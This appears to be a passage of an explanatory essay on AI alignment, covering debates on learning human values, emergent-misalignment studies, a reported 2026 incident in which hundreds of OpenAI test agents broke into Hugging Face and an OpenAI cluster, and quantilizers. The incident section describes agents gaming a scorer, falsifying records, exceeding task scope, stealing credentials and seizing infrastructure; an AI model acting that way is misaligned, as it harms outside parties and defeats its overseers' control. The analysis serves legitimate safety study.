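The reward models in those experiments learned from a limited number of human choices. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which touches on nearly everything people care about. Goals built from its concepts might therefore omit much less than goals engineers write by hand.

### Faces drawn from memory

Image models learn what a face looks like from photographs, without being given a list of its parts, yet the faces they produce nearly always have noses. Grace illustrates this with eight faces from a face-generating website, and says she didn't cherry-pick them. Almost none of the site's faces look obviously wrong to her, although she once saw a person whose face was neon green goo.

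She thinks people who try to write down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, and that people kept his conclusion after machine learning had changed the plan.

She also notes that people learn many of their own values from examples. A trained system's errors might therefore be about as large as the differences between people, and developers could shrink them with more data. She finds it hard to describe a small error that would be disastrous. One of her examples, valuing satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy, doesn't sound like a catastrophe. Another is a system that sees how little people do, concludes that they want the world to stay as it is, and crushes every effort to improve it.

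That example is more troubling than the one about joy, because the system has misread the evidence about what people want, and more evidence of the same kind would only make it more confident in that misreading.

Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that people are much better at recognizing a bad face than a good plan or future. They spot bad faces immediately, so they can easily keep them out of the training data. But some plans that look wonderful to the people labeling them may be harmful, and a model could learn the labelers' mistakes very accurately.

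### Learning what counts as similar

Whether a goal is close to the right one depends on how people measure closeness. Shifting a portrait slightly to the left may change nearly every pixel, but the result is still a good portrait. Erasing the nose changes only a few percent of the pixels. A program that compared pictures pixel by pixel would score the portrait without a nose as the better copy.

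The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended optimism with this point in an online discussion of Grace's 2019 essay. Another participant had argued that value is fragile under many simple measures of distance, and that nobody knows how to write down the right one. Shah replied that simple rules for vision or speech recognition would be fragile too, but machine learning handles both tasks well because it learns the measure of similarity from data. He saw no reason it couldn't do the same for values.

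Shah's opponent answered that a model can become excellent at predicting images without grouping things the way people do, and that even if its groups did match, people might have no reliable way to check. The opponent added that an engineer wouldn't build the world's largest bridge just because smaller bridges of the same design had stayed up. Shah said he was predicting what would probably happen and wasn't offering a guarantee.

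He also conceded that if developers froze a system's learned picture of human values and then made the system much more capable, the result was reasonably likely to be bad, though he wasn't sure. But he expected real systems to keep learning about values as they became more capable.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that he would take the face comparison seriously once the image that scored highest as a face looked human.

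His answer concerns a different task from the one image generators perform. A generator produces typical examples of what it has learned, and a well-trained one asked for its most typical face produces an ordinary face. A recognition network instead assigns a score to any image. When researchers search without other constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of such a network, they tend to get noise and fine repeating patterns.

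The quality of ordinary generated faces is good evidence about an AI system that proposes the sort of plan a sensible person might propose, because such a system resembles the generator. It is poor evidence about a system that searches through every possible plan for the highest score, which resembles the search for the most face-like image.

One reply is that agents don't usually try to exploit errors in their own concepts. Someone who wants a good marriage isn't looking for whatever would most strongly trigger the thought "this is a good marriage", which might be a drug or a skilful fraud. An AI system that used its concept of kindness to choose plans might likewise not search for plans that only seemed kind. This reply is reasonable for a system that judges its own plans, but it is less reassuring when developers train one model to raise another model's score, because training then favours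 whatever the second model scores too highly.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett applied similar reasoning to language models in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the alignment problem look easier than MIRI's researchers had expected.

Barnett takes the problem of specifying human values to mean producing an explicit function that can judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person can. In one of Yudkowsky's older essays, someone asks a genie to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The person didn't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Soares made the same point in a 2017 talk, using the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

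Barnett expects few such failures from language models. GPT-4 generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and it usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He predicted that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a similar model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as an adequate measure of human values.

He distinguishes this from a machine that merely understands people. Such a machine might lie about what it understood or say nothing, so nobody could use its understanding. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, and people can compare them with their own.

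MIRI's researchers had themselves considered learning values from data. In their 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, they observed that programming a rule to recognize cats is implausibly difficult but that a system can learn to recognize them. Barnett suspects they expected machines to understand language only shortly before matching people at nearly everything, which would have been too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected GPT-4's command of language so early.

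If Barnett is right, omissions are much less of a worry. Someone who writes the goal "maximize the distance from the building" has to remember to account for burns and broken bones, but wouldn't have to if they asked a language model about the plan. His proposal also makes it easier to supply the information a safe goal needs, because a brief instruction to consult the model brings in everything the model has learned about people.

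### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making it prefer what people value. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences. He compared progress in systems' understanding of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, useful parts that don't solve the main problem.

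MIRI's agenda uses evolution to illustrate the gap between understanding a goal and sharing it. Sex evolved because it produces children, but people who learn this don't give up contraception. Understanding the process that shaped them gives them no reason to change what they want.

Soares likewise said that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful system at any chosen target. He added that neither GPT-4's moral judgments nor an ordinary person's were in a form that anyone could safely hand to a superintelligent optimizer. He thought the best target was probably an indirect one, such as whatever careful people would conclude after reflection. Using a language model's imitation of those people would be riskier, because small flaws in imitating their reflection could grow into large differences in the result.

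Barnett had explicitly denied claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, so much of this reply addressed a claim he hadn't made. He does have some evidence that MIRI once considered specification important. A passage on Arbital, for example, suggests that a function giving the true value of any physical state of the universe would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. But being right about everything is a much higher standard than agreeing with an average person.

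Another critic objected that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask what is good would also be very short, but nobody thinks it would make AI safe. The comparison is partly unfair to Barnett, because the stranger would be slow and would know nothing about the situation, while a system could consult a language model before every decision.

A stronger objection is that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to describe, including bad ones. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of emerging:

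| How well the model understands people | Bits to describe "what people value" | Bits to describe "what earns high ratings" | How much likelier the wrong goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 1,000 | 995 | 32 times |
| Well | 20 | 15 | 32 times |

Both goals become far simpler, but the wrong one keeps its advantage. A model could therefore become much better at understanding people without becoming any more likely to pursue what they value. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

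### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model understands human values" can mean at least three things:

- **Representation:** the model contains the concept, so people can get accurate judgments about it from the model.
- **Dependence:** the concept guides the model's own behaviour.
- **Robustness:** the concept stays accurate when a strong optimizer searches for whatever scores highest on it.

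Barnett's evidence is mostly about representation, although GPT-4's tendency to follow people's intentions is some evidence of dependence. Yudkowsky doubts that dependence follows from representation. Soares's remark about faces is about robustness.

### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers now routinely ask language models to judge whether other models' answers are harmful, which roughly tests how well the judging models represent the concept of harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate answers from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (clearly evil). They also rated 200 randomly chosen answers by hand. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

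A correlation of 0.6 means either set of ratings accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the other. The judge can therefore detect differences between groups of answers but is unreliable on any single answer. People also disagree about how harmful an answer is, so even an ideal judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 1,000 answers, and agreement between models was again about 0.6. If the models shared a strong bias that people lacked, they should have agreed with one another more than with people. The similar levels of agreement are mildly reassuring, although the two comparisons used different samples.

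These tests used answers that nobody had optimized to please the judge, so they provide little evidence about robustness. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, the judge's top answer out of 100 would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above average according to people, compared with 2.5 according to the judge.

But suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the judge's top mark even though people find the answer worthless. A random sample of 200 answers, like the one Li and colleagues rated, would have only an 18 percent chance of containing such an answer. The judge would pick a trick answer 1 percent of the time when choosing the best of 10 answers, and 63 percent of the time when choosing from 1,000.

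Such tricks probably exist, since Yang and colleagues' models kept raising a weaker judge's score after a stronger judge's score had begun to fall. In the discussion after his post, Barnett accepted that optimizing a human-level description of values to the extreme might expose strange bugs. He hoped that many well-aligned systems of roughly human ability would help people find those bugs.

An AI's concepts might not need to stay accurate under every possible search. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a system whose motivations resemble rules or virtues doesn't need human-like concepts. Its motivations only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, which is a much easier standard than accuracy about every possible state of the world.

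The essay acknowledges that a system with even some long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its rules don't forbid. For example, the grid agent might record power cuts as maintenance. A capable system may also create situations that would otherwise never arise, so limiting the standard to the situations it encounters helps less as the system becomes more powerful.

### The same model with different instructions

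Another result from Li and colleagues bears directly on dependence. They gave four language models standing instructions to be evil, without changing the models' parameters. On 2,000 ordinary requests that people had typed into a chatbot website, the models' answers averaged 50 out of 100 for evil.

The instructions couldn't have removed the models' concepts of right and wrong, since the parameters hadn't changed. The models must have used some concept of evil to follow the instructions. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction, because a model can use the same concept of harm to avoid harm or to cause it.

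This doesn't show that representing human concepts is useless. The models were also following instructions as the researchers intended, which is the ability that impressed Barnett. Every improvement in a model's concepts helps whoever can control what its behaviour depends on, whether that is the developers or someone else.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can change behaviour in a similar way, with effects far beyond the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained chat models on code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

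According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code framed as educational. The last comparison suggests that the models learned something about the purpose of the code as well as how to write it.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They have also found it in models that learned to cheat on their rewards during reinforcement learning. Even training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it.

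This complicates Grace's argument that errors shrink with more data. She was thinking of small errors spread across everything a system learns. These models learned from sets of examples that were bad throughout but covered only one subject, and they then behaved badly on other subjects too.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training schedule that would teach a model bad behaviour in one subject without making it behave worse in others. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No schedule let the model learn the financial examples equally well while behaving noticeably better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the bad examples more closely also gave worse answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work they cite found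 that models learn general misbehaviour more easily and more stably than misbehaviour in one subject.

### Where the misbehaviour spreads

Li and colleagues tried to predict which requests would bring out harmful answers. Before the harmful training, they recorded the activity inside each model as it read the training examples and 822 other requests, then measured how far the activity for each request was from the average for the training examples. After the training, they rated the models' answers.

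The models gave more evil answers to requests closer to the training examples. The correlation between distance from those examples and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training data. For the same models without harmful training, it was about −0.07.

The relationship may be weaker than −0.73 for individual requests, because the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20. They also reported each network's best-performing layer, although many other layers gave similar results. For three of the four kinds of training data (all but insecure code), the closer requests also tended to be more open-ended, which might partly explain why they left more room for evil answers.

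The result is relevant to Shah's argument because the distances come from a measure of similarity that the models learned from data. That measure is useful because it predicts how far an error will spread, but it doesn't always match a human measure of similarity.

To test how much form matters, the researchers rewrote training examples without changing their content. One piece of bad medical advice said that starting an exercise routine disqualified people from giving blood for six months. The researchers rewrote it as a small program that applied the same false rule. Across models and datasets, changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

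They also compared the internal changes that different training data caused in a Qwen model. A score of 1 means two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training data compared with bad medical advice | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, written as conversation | 0.80 |
| The same bad medical advice, written as code | 0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes, written as code | −0.12 |

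Inside this model, a conversation containing bad medical advice and one expressing a love of bad recorder music produced more similar changes than the same medical advice did in two different formats. A person would say the two versions of the medical advice have more in common.

Differences like this can cause a remedy to make misalignment worse. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the internal direction associated with that model's own misbehaviour lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

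*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also warns about superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately and for good, largely because of the lengths of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misbehave and then behave well again.

### Human patterns or arbitrary goals

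These experiments offer optimists some encouragement. The errors led the models to produce insults, reckless advice and other misconduct that anyone would recognize, rather than to pursue a strange goal like making paperclips. If training errors usually make models reproduce patterns in human writing, an AI system's goals might be familiar even when something goes wrong.

Several groups of researchers think that, roughly, the effect occurs because a model learns many kinds of character from human writing and bad examples push it towards a villainous one. OpenAI researchers found internal features that resemble misaligned characters and showed that changing these features changes the misbehaviour. The harmless result for educational code fits this account, because a teacher who demonstrates a security hole isn't a villain.

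Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil character. If it did, they argue, harmful training should have much the same effect as telling a model to be evil. They compared four models on the 2,000 unfiltered requests and calculated the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code examples:

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
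|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | about 0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

After the harmful training, evil always decreased with distance, while the other two methods produced no consistent pattern. This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It is weaker evidence that training and instructions work in fundamentally different ways, because in Olmo the two produced almost the same correlation.

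The extra training may also partly erase the model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that training models on the lowest-rated answers from a chemistry forum caused broad misalignment, and that training on the highest-rated answers caused less but still some. Good chemistry answers can't have taught the models to act like villains, so some of the misalignment probably came from forgetting their safety training.

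Zhang and colleagues found that a misaligned model only modestly resembles the original model from before its safety training. On two large sets of questions, the correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores averaged about 0.3, which accounts for 9 percent of the variation. The resemblance should be stronger if forgetting were the whole explanation, so the content of the new training must matter too.

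The accounts based on characters and on forgetting both imply that the errors come from human writing, which is only partly encouraging because people have written a great deal about cruelty and revenge. Tomasik's argument about near misses applies here, since a system that pursued a human kind of malice could be worse than one with a goal unrelated to people.

The experiments would also have missed many other kinds of error. Li and colleagues asked their judge how harmful, deceptive or evil each answer was, and they chose the 822 requests because a model could answer them in an evil way. A model that had acquired a peculiar goal that did not seem evil might have received a low score. All these studies also rated answers to questions, which reveal little about what a powerful system would do if it had years to pursue a goal.

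The conditions that bring out the misbehaviour don't look very human either, because they include small changes to a question that wouldn't make a spiteful person pleasant. Li and colleagues added one or a few random fragments of text to the end of each of eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. They tried 200 additions and averaged the ratings of 30 answers for each. In the four models they report, the average rating for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the addition.

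The best-supported view is that training errors often produce recognizably human behaviour, but that where this behaviour appears depends on the model's own measure of similarity. Open malice is easy for developers to identify, but they have to test the model in many situations to find it. If the Olmo model trained on medical advice misbehaved at the same 4.5 percent rate on every question, a tester who asked eight questions once each would have a 69 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 100 answers, that chance would fall to about 1 percent.

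## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

The studies of emergent misalignment rated models' written answers to questions. In July 2026, OpenAI got unplanned evidence of how its models would act when given several days to earn a score. During a test of hacking skill, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a language model that worked through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results.

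### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other approach. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products.

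Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's developers hadn't intended this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

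An agent that wants to do what OpenAI asked may behave identically to one that wants only a high score, as long as the task is solvable. If the task is impossible, the agent that wants only a high score has a reason to cheat, while the other should report that it is stuck.

### Who took part and what they were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In late July and August, it let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained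 to persist and collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, though early coverage, such as that of Fortune (2026), said that they were looking for the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without hacking the software. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them fool this check.

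The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| What the agent hoped to gain | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or passwords for general use | 66 |
| Whatever it might happen to find | 44 |
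| A reset of the software it had to hack | 25 |
| Help for other agents | 21 |

Another 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The classifier labelled about 60 of the 100 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

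The check that the agents expected didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Adding a check for cheating may not fix a proxy goal. The agents expected such a check, and many tried to deceive it instead of going back to the permitted method. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained entries that an agent had successfully falsified, although all the examples they found were small trials. Some Wells Fargo employees had similarly evaded a check by changing customers' contact details so that the customers would not receive satisfaction surveys.

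### The harm and how it ended

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. They obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems, read a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. During the attack, they used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

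Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had full control of one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test. On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already announced, and disclosed its role the next day.

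OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. It later shut down the research model, paused some training of models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August.

### Evidence that the goal was at fault

The agents behaved as if their goal were to score well and they cared very little about other people's property or the limits of the task. They understood those limits. The investigators found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond the task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Their behavior illustrates Yudkowsky's point that an AI can understand what people want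 without being motivated to do it.

OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests where such a goal could have come from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site provided no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Both rewards depended only on the result, not on how the agent achieved it, which is the feature of consequentialist goals that worried Marklund and colleagues. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

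Agents were also more likely to join the message board if OpenAI had allowed them to reason for longer. This fits the pessimists' prediction that a flaw in a goal does more damage when a system pursues the goal further. It doesn't prove that trying harder made the agents less scrupulous, because an agent that works for longer also has more chances to come across a message board.

Other evidence suggests that the agents' goal was more complicated than getting a high score. Many agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse to run them, although some of these agents had already concluded that they couldn't pass. OpenAI thinks the agents adopted goals from one another, and that their habit of contacting other agents came from their training in teamwork.

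The agents also gave other people's interests some weight. One asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using its stolen access. A few agents refused to take part. Most were not stopped by these concerns, so their goals seem to have given other people's interests far too little weight, rather than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, because it is about attributes that a goal omits entirely.

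### Evidence that supervision was at fault

Many observers drew a more ordinary lesson, that OpenAI's oversight had failed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs of trouble and failed to act on others. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

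OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, who blamed the roughly 200 impossible tasks for setting off the incident.

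These failures explain why the agents succeeded and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they tried. A human security tester who couldn't break into the assigned software might be tempted to cheat, but very few would break into another company, even if nobody was watching. The impossible tasks don't fully explain why the agents tried either, since an agent could have reported that its task was impossible.

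The best evidence for blaming the set-up is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its public products use, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, there would have been about 7 instead of 700. Seven agents might never have found one another, but they might still have been enough to carry out the attack, because a single agent could share a discovery with all the rest.

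However, this result doesn't rule out a fault in the goal. Standing instructions work partly by changing what a model tries to do, so the experiment suggests that the models could respect limits but often didn't without a reminder. That failure is a fault in what guides their behaviour, though it may be easy to correct.

OpenAI accepts both explanations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its remedies include tighter isolation and monitoring, and rewards that depend on how an agent completes a task and whether it stops safely when the task is impossible. The reward change resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep adding neglected attributes to the proxy. Neth's objection applies here too, because OpenAI learned how badly its rewards had neglected these attributes only after the agents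 had broken into another company.

### What optimists and pessimists can claim

Optimists can point out that a large group of capable agents with a flawed goal did limited harm. The agents stole data and access, but a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Their deception mostly targeted an automated scorer, and OpenAI and the outside investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Some agents that lost their access decided to wait. Others knowingly ended their own runs to help the group, which doesn't fit Russell's premise that a capable system will prefer to keep itself running. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could shut the model down and change its training.

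Pessimists can answer that the most important limits on the agents came from outside their goals. Hugging Face revoked their access, an unexplained event ended many of their runs, and a security alert exposed the rest. Outside limits also often contain the harm that people and companies do, and Grace's optimism depends partly on them. But OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, and by then they controlled one of OpenAI's clusters. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or passwords for general use also fit the other half of Russell's premise, that capable systems will try to acquire resources.

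The investigators think the agents became less active at Hugging Face partly because they found nothing there that helped them trick the scorer. Their goal therefore gave some protection, but it was weak because it depended on what Hugging Face happened to have on its servers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

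On balance, the incident supports the pessimists' account of how harm begins more than their prediction that it ends in catastrophe. As that account predicts, the agents sacrificed something their goal gave too little weight, and people outside the test were worse off. But the loss was far from catastrophic, and the agents never had enough power to show whether it could become so.

### What one incident cannot show

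We can't tell from the incident how often flawed goals lead to attacks like this. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 3.5 percent of them attacked Hugging Face, but nearly all of those using the message board at the time did. The 700 attackers also weren't independent cases, because they were copies of two models, mostly of one, and were reading one another's messages.

The incident also doesn't show which conditions caused the attack. The agents had impossible tasks, long running times, weakened safeguards and contact with one another, all at once. The test asked them to hack, which may have made hacking another target seem natural. OpenAI found related behaviour in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, so the instruction to hack can't be the whole explanation. But nobody has published an experiment that changes these conditions one at a time.

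The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show what drives its behaviour.

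According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question, so it doesn't show whether agents willing to steal data for a better chance of passing a test would also have destroyed the data.

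## Quantilizers, which choose among good actions instead of the best

Limits outside the goal did the most to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Builders can also limit a system's search for the highest-scoring action. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system that picks at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the best one. She proved a limit on how much harm the system can do, even if nobody knows where its goal is wrong.

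### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy goal, a base distribution and a fraction q. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. Take the base distribution, such as the actions a human might take.
2. Rank these actions by their expected score on the proxy goal.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

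Suppose an office manager asks an AI system to reduce the electricity bill, and the proxy is the share of the bill saved. With q set to 10 percent, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Chance that a human would choose it | Share of the bill saved | Chance that the quantilizer chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all power, including the fire alarms | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Replace the old lighting | 9.99% | 30% | 99.9% |
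| Turn down the heating | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Remind staff to switch things off | 50% | 1% | 0% |

A maximizer would cut the power every time. The quantilizer would do so once in a thousand tries and otherwise replace the lighting. On average, the quantilizer would save about 30 percent of the bill, compared with 7 percent for a human. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes such a system as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. If q is 100 percent, the system imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions a human might take.

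### Why the harm stays limited

The quantilizer drops most actions and divides the probability of each remaining one by q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller increase.) For every action, therefore,

quantilizer's probability ≤ base probability ÷ q

Now give each action a number for the harm it does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by that number and adding up all the actions gives

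quantilizer's expected harm ≤ base distribution's expected harm ÷ q

The limit on harm holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected proxy score. The limit caps each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability, and a quantilizer maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as their caps allow.

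Suppose a human would cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, and q is 1 percent. The quantilizer then causes a disaster in at most one decision out of 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the bound allows an expected 1 disaster, compared with 0.01 for the human. If the decisions are independent and the rate is as high as the bound permits, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day could therefore pose a large total risk, even though the risk from each decision is small.

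The actual rate reaches the bound only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent. The rate stays at one in a million if the proxy ranks disasters no higher than other actions, and the quantilizer is safer than the human if the proxy ranks them low.

A smaller q brings less and less benefit for the extra risk. If the proxy scores of the base actions follow a bell curve, the trade-off is as follows:

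| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

By the same argument, if the proxy overrates base actions by ε on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choices by at most ε/q on average. In the earlier example of a million plans, the average error was only 0.0001 points, but a maximizer always picked the one plan that the proxy overrated. If every plan is equally likely under the base distribution, a 1 percent quantilizer picks that plan at most once in 10,000 tries on average, and its choices are worth at most 0.01 points less on average than the proxy predicts. This limit doesn't grow with the number of plans, but it holds only if the average error is measured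 on the quantilizer's base distribution.

### Where the guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizing with full optimization and with plain imitation. Carey assumes that the proxy doesn't overrate people's demonstrations by much on average. Under that assumption, which method has the best guarantee depends on how the proxy can be wrong about individual actions.

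Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If overrating is limited and underrating is not, either optimization or imitation has the best guarantee. This fits the earlier result that a maximizer can do only limited harm when its goal never overrates anything by much. If neither kind of error is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

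A proxy that can underrate actions without limit causes trouble because the hidden benefits of some human actions can offset the hidden harm of others. Suppose one in every hundred decisions by a factory's managers cuts a corner on safety, costing the public 1,000 units, and one in a hundred reports a hazard, saving the public 1,000 units. The two cancel out, so the managers seem harmless on average. If the proxy is profit and cutting corners is the most profitable option, a 1 percent quantilizer will cut corners every time and never report a hazard. The bound still holds, because the managers' gross harm averages 10 units per decision and the quantilizer's is 100 times that. But people who looked only at the managers' net effect would expect the quantilizer to do no harm.

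Taylor identified this weakness too. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

### Tests in three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In the first, the true goal was to drive a car to a finish line quickly, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In the second, the true goal was for a hopping robot to stay up and move forward, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, the true goal in a pinball game included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and earn points indefinitely, and the proxy was the ordinary score.

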